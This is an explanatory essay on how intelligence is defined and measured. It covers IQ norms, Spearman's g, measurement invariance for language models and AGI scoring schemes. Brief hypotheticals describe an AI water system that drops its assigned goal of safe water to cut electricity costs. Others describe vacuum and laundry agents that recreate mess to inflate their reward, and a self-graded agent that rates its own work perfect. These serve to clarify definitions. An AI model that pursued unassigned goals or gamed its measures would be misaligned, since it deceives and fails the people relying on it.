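# Three definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, effective action in novel situations, and sustaining values

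## What makes one definition of intelligence better than another?

Intelligence covers abilities such as reasoning, learning and solving problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the middle of the twentieth century, but neither group has settled on one definition. This matters in practice because the answer to how intelligent a machine is can depend on whether the person asking wants to know how well it scores on tests, acts in situations that are new to it, or keeps something of value going over time.

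Suppose a town's water company installs a software system to keep the drinking water safe. The system outscores nearly everyone on standard reasoning tests. In its second week, a main bursts in a way nobody had planned for, and the system reroutes the supply within minutes. After a month, it starts to neglect water quality and focuses instead on cutting the electricity bill, which it does very well, though nobody asked it to put that first.

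On the psychometric definition, intelligence is the ability, or set of abilities, that psychologists infer from performance on standardised mental tests. The best-known measure from these tests is IQ, which is scaled so that a reference population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15. By this standard, the water system is highly intelligent and the lapse after a month is irrelevant.

The action-based, or decision-theoretic, definition equates intelligence with choosing actions that can be expected to achieve an agent's goals. Russell and Norvig's university textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the field's aim as machines that can work out how to act "effectively and safely in a wide variety of novel situations". The system's response to the burst main counts heavily in its favour under this definition. The later weeks are harder to score because the result depends on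 whether the scorer uses the goal the company set or the one the system has come to pursue.

On the value-sustaining definition, intelligence is at least partly the ability to keep valued things in existence or in force as conditions change. The water system has failed to do this. The label "value-sustaining" describes a family of proposals rather than a single author's definition.

### Definitions, tests and mechanisms

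Some disputes about intelligence come from confusing what it is, how to detect it and what produces it. These are easier to tell apart in the case of physical fitness. A doctor might define fitness as the capacity to keep up hard exertion. A timed run tests it, and the heart, lungs and muscles are the mechanism that produces it. A runner who takes a short cut gets a better time without getting any fitter, so the test can give a wrong result even if the definition is right.

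The psychologist Hans Eysenck distinguished three senses of "intelligence" by letter. Intelligence A is the biological basis of mental ability, B is the expression of A in everyday behaviour, and C is performance on psychometric tests. Edwin Boring, by contrast, defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, separates the definition of intelligence from tests of it.

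A thought experiment in Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives a good reason to side with Legg and Hutter in separating the definition of intelligence from tests of it. Of two AI systems, only one has been trained on material that overlaps with an IQ test. That system may score higher even if the other is better at other things. Anyone who equates intelligence with the score has to accept that the first system is more intelligent, while anyone who separates definition from test can call the result a faulty measurement.

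Definitions also differ on whether a system's inner workings matter. Some researchers hold that an artificial system is intelligent only if its inner workings resemble those of a brain, a view that Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, labels "Structure-AI". Legg and Hutter disagree. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, and their definition leaves open which capacities produce it, including some that humans may lack. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, shows how mechanisms with almost nothing in common can give the same answers. Engineers and schoolchildren once looked up square roots in huge printed tables, and a calculator now finds them with a five-line program.

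A system's mechanism still matters to whoever has to build it. No one could build a table listing the right move for every possible history of a chess game, because it would need at least 10^150 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mechanism also matters for forecasting. Two water systems might behave identically throughout a two-week trial, then behave differently in week five because of an internal difference that the trial didn't test.

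### The vocabulary of agents

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that senses dirt and moves towards it. The term is a tool for analysis rather than a natural category. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that "chooses" to display 4, but this wouldn't help anyone understand calculators better.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent tries to reach. A taxi driver's goal of getting a passenger to the station, for example, is either met or missed.

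A performance measure is the standard by which someone scores an agent's results, and it usually comes from outside the agent. *Intelligent Agents* shows how easily a designer can choose a bad one. If a vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back and clean it again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each moment works better. The measure should also depend on the state of the floor, not on the machine's assessment of its work, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by wrongly rating its work as perfect.

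A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It can settle choices that a goal alone leaves open. For example, the taxi driver might have to choose between the motorway, which takes 20 minutes four times in five and 60 minutes otherwise, and a back road that always takes 30. A driver who wants to save time takes the motorway, because it averages 28 minutes. But if the passenger's train leaves in 35 minutes and only catching it matters, the back road is better, because it always gets the passenger there in time and the motorway does so with probability 0.8. The best route depends on the utility function, even though the travel times are the same in both cases.

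Values are what an agent treats as worth bringing about or protecting. If a gardener waters an old apple tree through a drought and takes cuttings when it begins to die, the gardener values that tree or its fruit. An agent's values need not be good, since a smuggler can protect a route as carefully as the gardener tends the tree.

The water company's performance measure was safe water, but the system's behaviour after a month fits a utility function that puts cheap electricity first. Either something in the system changed, or its utility function never matched the company's measure and nothing in the early weeks exposed the mismatch. If the company measured safe water over a whole year, the system would also score poorly under the action-based definition. The action-based and value-sustaining definitions therefore differ less when the measure is set from outside and the trial runs long enough.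 They still differ on whether holding to a purpose is part of intelligence or a separate virtue, closer to reliability.

### Some seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that it "means getting better over time". The cyberneticist Kevin Warwick called it "the mental ability to sustain successful life", which is close to defining it as sustaining values.

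Legg and Hutter concede that no definition is objectively correct, but they think some are more concise, precise and general than others. They also think many of the 70 definitions they collected express the same idea in different words. They find three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual interacting with an environment, it relates to the individual's success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. Together, these features give a version of the action-based definition.

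The overlap between definitions is weak evidence about which one to adopt, because counting them favours whatever the contributors to reference books and AI journals already had in mind. Being in the minority doesn't make Warwick's entry wrong. Objections to particular definitions are better evidence that the choice is not arbitrary, because anyone can check them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter point out that defining intelligence as abstract thinking only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Defining it as the possession of knowledge raises the question of whether a library is intelligent. If survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

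### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) developed a general method for cases like this, which he called explication. It replaces "an inexact, prescientific concept, the explicandum" (Carnap, quoted in De Benedetto 2023), with a new and exact one, the explicatum. The first step is to specify which use of the word is at issue. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not in "true friend". Wang similarly sets aside the commercial usage in which "intelligent" just means "better" or "more powerful".

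Carnap then judged a candidate by four criteria, all of them matters of degree.

*Similarity* to ordinary use keeps the new concept on the old subject. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with intelligence. A definition can still depart from ordinary use for a good reason. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped doing so because a narrower concept served their research better. For intelligence, Wang requires that a working definition fit an ordinary human being and not rule out non-human intelligence by its wording alone.

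*Exactness* means that a definition gives clear rules for using the term. Wang therefore objects to definitions that use "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", because those words need defining at least as much as "intelligence" does.

*Fruitfulness* is how useful a concept is for stating general laws and guiding research. "Warmer than" is more fruitful than "warm", and temperature in degrees is more fruitful still. But a numerical concept isn't always fruitful. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity through precisely described tests, then dropped it when they found no laws connecting it with anything else.

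*Simplicity* comes last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between candidates that did about equally well otherwise.

Peter Strawson objected to this method, arguing that to replace a vague concept with an exact one is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology* recounts, that many such problems come from vague ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. His reply seems fair for some puzzles but less so for intelligence. People who wonder whether a machine is intelligent often want to know whether to trust it with something, and stating that question precisely doesn't make it disappear. Defining intelligence as sustaining values is especially open to Strawson's objection, because a critic can always say that the definition describes loyalty or care instead.

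Choosing a definition by Carnap's four criteria requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Wang describes the final choice as a compromise, a weighted sum in which researchers set the weights subjectively. The definition's purpose narrows the choice of weights considerably. A school that wants to know which pupils will need help has reason to value IQ tests' record of predicting academic performance. A water company about to leave a system unattended for a year needs a concept that helps it predict how the system will behave after the first month.

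There doesn't have to be a single best definition. Carnap found that people arguing about probability were using one word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, so he explicated them separately. Chen opposes such a split for intelligence and wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether the comparison is between two people, two AI systems or one of each.

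### The criteria applied to humans and AI

Chen's January 2026 paper applies the criteria to six definitions with that single meaning in mind. Exactness now also requires key words to mean the same for humans and machines. "Memory" fails this requirement because memory can be added to a computer but not to a person. To judge fruitfulness, Chen asks whether researchers can test for intelligence as defined at a reasonable cost, and whether the test results carry over to the outside world. Chen considers a definition inadequate if it has a serious deficiency on any one criterion. Chen's verdicts, in brief, are as follows.

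| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test score | Too narrow: leaves out infants and animals | Good, unless AI gets its own tests | High for humans, doubtful for AI | Poor: many subtests and assumptions |
| Complex problem solving | Close to AI practice, but narrow specialists can score well | Poor: "complex" varies by solver | Weak where problems have no known answer | Excellent |
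| Reward maximisation | Poor: allows perverse behaviour | "Reward" differs for humans and AI | No common reward to compare | Among the best |
| Adaptation to environments | Too broad: may admit bacteria | Can be high | No one can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiency | Poor: ranks children above adults | "Learning" differs for humans and AI | Satisfactory | Weaker: assumes unlimited data and computing |
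| Prediction | Weak link to action: admits weather forecasting | Humans and AI predict in different forms | High | Excellent |

By Chen's scoring the best candidate is a seventh, Chen's own, which builds on prediction.

Scoring the definitions is useful because it makes each objection explicit, so a reader can disagree with it. Some of the scoring is uneven, though. Chen marks the IQ definition down on simplicity because the tests have many parts and a complicated scoring system, but marks problem solving up because almost everyone understands the phrase. This compares the complexity of a test with the wording of a definition. Chen also faults reward maximisation for favouring a child who grabs one marshmallow now over a child who waits for more. That holds only if the scorer looks at each step separately. An agent that maximises its total reward over time will wait whenever waiting increases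 that total.

One of Chen's objections concerns a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes. The robot might soil clean clothes so that it has more to wash, which Chen takes as a reason to deny that reward maximisation captures what people mean by intelligence. The vacuum cleaner did the same thing with its dirt, yet *Intelligent Agents* treats it as perfectly rational and blames the designer's choice of measure. Carnap's criteria don't settle whether the fault lies in the definition of intelligence or in the chosen goal, because people's ordinary use of "intelligent" supports both views.

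None of the six definitions is about keeping a purpose over time. Adaptation comes closest, since Chen explains it, for living things, as the pursuit of a survival advantage. But adaptation faces the objection about bacteria, and a definition based on sustaining values would face the same objection if it required only persistence.

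## What does an IQ score measure, and can it measure a machine?

### How a test score becomes an IQ

An IQ starts as a raw score, usually the number of questions that someone answers correctly. To interpret it, psychologists compare it with the scores of a norm group, a large sample of people that represents the population. Suppose someone scores 38 on a test on which the norm group averages 30 with a standard deviation of 8. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) That person is 8 points above the average, which is exactly one standard deviation, so the standardised score, written z, is 1. The IQ follows from a fixed rule:

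z = (38 − 30) / 8 = 1

IQ = 100 + 15 × z = 115

If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 84% of people score lower than this, which puts the person at the 84th percentile.

An IQ is therefore a rank among people. The same 38 correct answers give an IQ of 107.5, at about the 69th percentile, against a norm group that averages 34 with the same spread. The scale also has no zero point, so someone with an IQ of 120 isn't 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

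Norms also go out of date. Raw scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century by roughly three IQ points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, a performance that earned an IQ of 100 in 1950 would earn about 85 against the norms of 2000. Few psychologists conclude that the average adult of 1950 was close to intellectual disability. The rise at least partly reflects changes in the tests or in people's familiarity with that kind of puzzle.

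An IQ test's norm group includes very few people at the extremes of the scale. In a norm group of 2,000, only about three would have an IQ above 145, so any higher score depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution. This rarely affects people's scores, but it matters for a machine that answers nearly every question correctly.

### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists sum up performance on many different tasks in one number because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The English psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), researchers have since found the same pattern of positive correlations, called the "positive manifold", in many populations and with many sets of tests. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation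 in scores.

Spearman's explanation was a general factor, g, that contributes to every test. In his model, a person's score on any one test has three parts:

score = loading × g + specific part + error

The loading shows how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part is ability needed only for this test, and the error comes from factors such as luck and tiredness. If every quantity is measured in standard deviations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a matrix puzzle with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. A digit-repetition test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate with the vocabulary test at 0.40.

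This makes the model testable. For any four tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4, because both products equal the product of the four tests' loadings. This equality often fails for real tests. For example, two tests of word knowledge correlate more strongly than their loadings on g imply, which suggests they also share something narrower than g.

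Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, concluded in 1938 that there were seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) points out that his view and Spearman's are compatible if abilities form a hierarchy. The best-known hierarchy is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three levels. The top level is g. The second consists of broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what someone has learned) and processing speed. The third consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of words. The broad abilities are distinct, since fluid reasoning declines with age while crystallised knowledge grows. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests now follow the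 CHC approach.

### Does g cause the correlations?

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, and hardly anyone doubts that it exists. Psychological g would be something in the mind or brain that causes those correlations. Spearman thought of it as "mental energy", and later researchers have proposed neural efficiency or a network linking the front and back of the brain.

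Several theories explain the correlations without any such cause. The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory of 1916. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share about 36 processes, and if all the processes count equally, their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. A general factor will then appear in the statistics even though no process contributes to every test.

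Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more psychological version of this idea. Most tests require some of the same executive processes, such as holding a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who keeps losing track of the question will do badly on both a verbal puzzle and a spatial one, however good their vocabulary or spatial sense.

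In the mutualism theory of Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities that begin unrelated become correlated because they help each other grow during childhood. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary gets more out of reading, and reading gives practice in reasoning. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a fifth of the other's level. If the two limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, the adult abilities will still correlate at about 0.38.

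The g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so g doesn't depend on one publisher's choice of puzzles. Defenders of a real g can cite this, but Thomson's theory predicts it too, since any two large and varied sets of tests will draw on most of the same processes. Correlations between test scores at one moment can't settle the matter, and following people over time is more informative. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) twice tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and found that those with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, unlike the theory of a single fixed cause, though one study over a short stretch of development can't rule out either explanation.

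These theories rely heavily on assumptions about human beings that may not hold for machines. A person's score on matrix puzzles helps predict their vocabulary because something in human brains or childhoods links the two. In a machine with neither, abilities may be linked differently or not at all, and only tests on machines can show which.

### Boring's dictum and what scores predict

In a 1923 magazine article, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. He was writing during a public dispute over what army and school testing had shown, and he meant the definition more modestly than its reputation suggests, as a narrow starting point to be extended once further observation allowed. He also thought psychologists should have chosen a more technical word than "intelligence".

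Critics object that the definition is circular. If intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, there is no way to decide which tests are intelligence tests, and a publisher could call a juggling test one. One reply is that juggling would hardly correlate with the other tests, but someone still had to choose those tests. Sprinting, jumping and throwing also correlate with one another, so a psychologist who started with those would extract a general factor of athletic ability.

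A better reply is that the scores predict things other than test results. Pothos and Widdows list academic success, job performance, health and length of life. A 2015 meta-analysis by Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples with more than 105,000 pupils and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence scores and school grades, after statistical corrections. Squaring that correlation shows that the scores and grades share about 29% of their variation.

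General mental ability correlates less strongly with job performance than psychologists long believed. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51, and textbooks repeated that figure for two decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31, which lowers the shared variation from 26% to about 10%.

The revision depends on a correction for "range restriction". If an employer hires only high scorers, researchers can measure job performance only among people with similar scores, and the correlation between score and performance will be smaller than it would be among all applicants. Analysts therefore adjust it upwards. But many studies test people whom the employer had already hired without using that test. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had applied a large adjustment to these studies without good grounds. In a later analysis of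 studies from this century, covering about 40,000 workers, Sackett's group found a raw correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that existing employees can have a narrow range of scores even if the test wasn't used to hire them, because employers select on qualities related to it and weak performers leave. Making no adjustment would then understate the correlation between scores and job performance. The objection is reasonable, but it supports adjusting only where there is evidence of how narrow the range is, and for many old studies there is none. On either side's numbers, scores partly predict how well a person will do a job but leave most of the variation in performance unexplained.

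Because IQ scores predict people's success, the psychometric definition is not merely circular when applied to people. This doesn't show that whatever the tests measure causes the success, since family income and schooling can affect both. A score that predicts a clerk's performance at work may not predict a machine's. By Boring's definition, a machine would still be intelligent to the extent that it scored well, but there would be no evidence that its score predicted its performance at work.

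### When does a score mean the same thing for a machine?

Psychologists met a version of this problem long before AI, when they gave one test to people who spoke different languages or came from different cultures. Their condition for a fair comparison is measurement invariance, meaning that the test has to measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, explains it with a model of how each answer depends on the underlying trait:

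score on an item = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept sets how easy the item is for a group, and the loading sets how strongly the item depends on the trait. Under strong invariance, the intercepts, loadings and noise are the same for both groups, so two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. Under one weaker form, only the loadings match, and researchers can compare how traits relate to one another within each group but cannot tell which group has more of the trait.

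Digit-repetition tests show how this can fail. People find it hard to hold more than about seven digits in mind, and the number they can repeat is informative about their reasoning. A language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce text) can copy the digits from its input. Its perfect score reflects a different intercept, and probably a different loading too.

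Raven's Progressive Matrices are visual puzzles in which the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored worse than most people when given the puzzles as images, but 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when given descriptions in words. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models' weakness was in perception, not reasoning. That is plausible, but whoever writes the description has already picked out which shapes and positions matter, which is part of solving the puzzle. Either way, such a model has no single Raven's score, because its score depends on how the puzzles are presented.

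The most direct checks of invariance so far come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study of three language models whose answers to a standard questionnaire lacked the five-factor pattern found in people. The models also tended to agree with both an item and its opposite. Yet their answers were consistent enough to pass the usual check of a scale's reliability, so a researcher who ran only that check would have thought the questionnaire worked. Questions about personality have no right answers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to IQ tests, but it does show that a test can produce consistent scores while measuring something other than what it was designed to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that standardising a human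 test makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't establish that the test measures the same construct in a machine.

Norms raise a separate difficulty. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a study that scored nine models with the ordinary IQ formula, using the mean and standard deviation of the human population. The formula converts any raw score into an IQ. On the test with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 8, a machine that answers 60 questions correctly gets an IQ of about 156. That correctly gives its distance from the human average, but we would also expect a person with an IQ of 156 to be able to do other things, and the formula gives no basis for expecting them of a machine.

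The machine may also have seen the questions, as in Chen's thought experiment. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, where many test items and their answers appear. A standard model of test items, which the same nine-model study used, shows how much this could matter. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. With a = 1, a test-taker of average ability (0) has a 12% chance on a hard item of difficulty 2. If exposure to the answer makes the item as easy as one of difficulty −2, the chance rises to 88% with no change in ability. People can cheat in the same way, but test publishers keep their items secret and few people memorise a substantial part of a library.

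Even when the questions are new, a good score can have more than one explanation. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a system that passes a test of legal questions. Its success might show general legal reasoning, an ability to answer questions when given the relevant text, or recognition of question types from familiar sources. All three explanations are consistent with every answer on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how the system will do when a lawyer asks for research on current law. More questions of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Assuming the broadest one can have real consequences. Vendors of legal research tools advertised that their tools' design prevented invented answers, but an independent evaluation later found such answers to more than 17% of queries.

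### IQ-type results for language models

In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave several language models an adapted version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, and scored the answers against human norms. The test has separate indices for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Most models were at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and the 99.5th for working memory. On perceptual reasoning, the models that could process images ranked between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles.

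These results are old by the standards of the field, but the uneven profile is still instructive. A model at the 98th, 99.5th and 1st percentiles in three areas would have scores of about 131, 139 and 65, which average about 112. A person with an IQ of 112 is usually somewhat above average at most things, but this model is exceptional at two things and very poor at a third, so the average describes none of them.

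*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a similar test of early and more recent models. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers by the test's criteria and ranked the models against the human norm group. The project also included a new set of tests designed for AI. Such tests avoid the secrecy and format problems of the human test, but they lack the century of human data that made IQ scores informative.

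### Do models have a general factor of their own?

If human norms don't carry over, researchers can treat the models themselves as the population and test whether their scores correlate as people's do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI). A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They interpreted this factor as achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly resemble tests of crystallised knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

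Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Most models lacked scores on many benchmarks, so the main analysis used 19 models with complete results on five, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% in humans.

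That doesn't mean general intelligence is stronger in models than in people, because the sample runs from a weak model of 2023 to much more capable ones released after September 2024. Testing children aged 4 to 18 together would also produce very high correlations, because older children do better at everything. Krakauer corrected for this by removing each benchmark's trend over time, and the share fell to 77%. Scores also rise together because models learn from overlapping text, companies work to improve their results on the same well-known benchmarks, and more computing power helps with most tasks. A general factor with these sources would be statistically real, but it would partly measure the size of the training budget.

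Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. The change may be real, since specialised training could well make abilities less correlated, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges.

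After subtracting the general factor from the five benchmarks, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of trade-offs hidden beneath general ability. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. When five tests load almost equally on a factor, as these do, removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score, so the five remainders for each model sum to about zero. The average correlation among the remainders is then about −1/4 whether or not there are trade-offs. Which pairs stay positive could still be informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. These pairings are sensible, but they come from only 19 models.

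A single number can still be useful for tracking models against one another. The *eci frontier trend* table from Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, gives a score of 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 162 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. These scores look like IQs but aren't set relative to the human average, so reading 162 as a rank among people would be the kind of mistake that checks for measurement invariance are meant to prevent.

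### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) tries to apply the psychometric definition to machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes ten broad abilities from CHC theory and specifies tasks for each, many adapted from human tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

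They applied the scheme to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with these results:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
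| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on memory storage because neither kept learning from experience after its training ended. A user could explain a company's filing system on Monday and have to explain it again on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues expect developers to hide such gaps with "capability contortions", which use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. For example, a model can appear to remember a long project if someone gives it the whole record each time, but this becomes slow and expensive as the record grows to weeks of work.

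In August 2026, the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no later model has an official score. In October 2025, Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, personally forecast a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The scheme borrows from IQ testing but has no norm group, which an IQ score requires. People grade the models by hand against task descriptions, and 100% stands for mastery of everything on the list, including calculus, the geometry of molecules and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would fall short, but the paper reports no human scores, so it is unclear by how much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, criticises earlier measures for this omission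 and for covering too little of human cognition. It proposes giving unpublished tests to every system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, under the same conditions and with the same tools. That would supply a norm group but would not establish measurement invariance, because a machine and a person could still solve the same test using abilities that generalise differently.

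Other critics object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It gets nine points towards general intelligence from speed alone, though it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the total.

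Fourati proposes a stricter way of combining the ten scores. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a system that scores 100 and 0 on two abilities gets the same result as one that scores 50 on both. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives 0 to the first and 50 to the second. Fourati calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary one to one that penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does, and then averages the results. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (the figure in an early version of the paper) to 24%.

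Penalising gaps makes sense if the abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on memory, but the new numbers are fragile. A zero on any ability would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give nearly 40%. No test can distinguish a model whose ability to store memories is 1% of an adult's from one whose ability is a millionth, yet this choice more than doubles the result. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but agreement with one other test of a narrower ability is weak support for a measure of general intelligence.

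Another complaint concerns what counts as the machine's own ability. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the scheme bars external tools from the memory tests but lets GPT-5 write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, with no clear principle for allowing one and forbidding the other. The distinction does look hard to draw, since writing things down also uses one strength to cover for another weakness. The question doesn't arise in human tests because everyone agrees that a notebook is not part of the person. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

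### Strange intelligence

Each of these disputes assumes that there is a correct way to add up the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They start from a version of the action-based definition, in which a system is generally intelligent if it can use information to reach varied goals in varied environments. They see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight the very many possible goals and environments. For any formula that yields a single number, they argue, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

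GPT-5, for example, was more than halfway to AGI by one formula and less than a quarter of the way by another, even though both used almost identical data.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that making human performance the standard doesn't solve the problem. People learn language easily and find abstract logic hard, and they can't detect electric fields in water as some fish can. A scale built around human strengths will rate other minds by how closely they resemble people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unexpected ways, sometimes within a single subject. On their view, the puzzle-solving that an IQ test samples may go along with broader abilities in humans, but a high score from a machine is no evidence that it has those abilities.

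The argument also limits what critics of AI can conclude. If a system's errors follow an unfamiliar pattern, a mistake that no child would make doesn't show that the system lacks general intelligence, just as failing to multiply ten-digit numbers mentally doesn't show that a person lacks it. Testers who search for embarrassing failures will always find some. Those failures show where the system goes wrong, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on it there.

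The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. In her view, abilities can work against each other. For example, young children's rapidly changing minds make them flexible and quick to learn but poor at long-term planning.

If "general intelligence" means only that human abilities tend to go together, Gopnik's claim is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's more careful claim holds, but it has limits. Some comparisons need no weights. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on every row of the table, so any formula in which higher scores raise the total will rank it at least as high on those tests. In other cases, a purpose can supply the weights. A company that wants software to answer letters has good reason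 to weight reading heavily and ignore rhythm, and the result isn't arbitrary for that company. The argument does rule out a single number that ranks every kind of mind for every purpose, and there was never evidence that an IQ score could do that.

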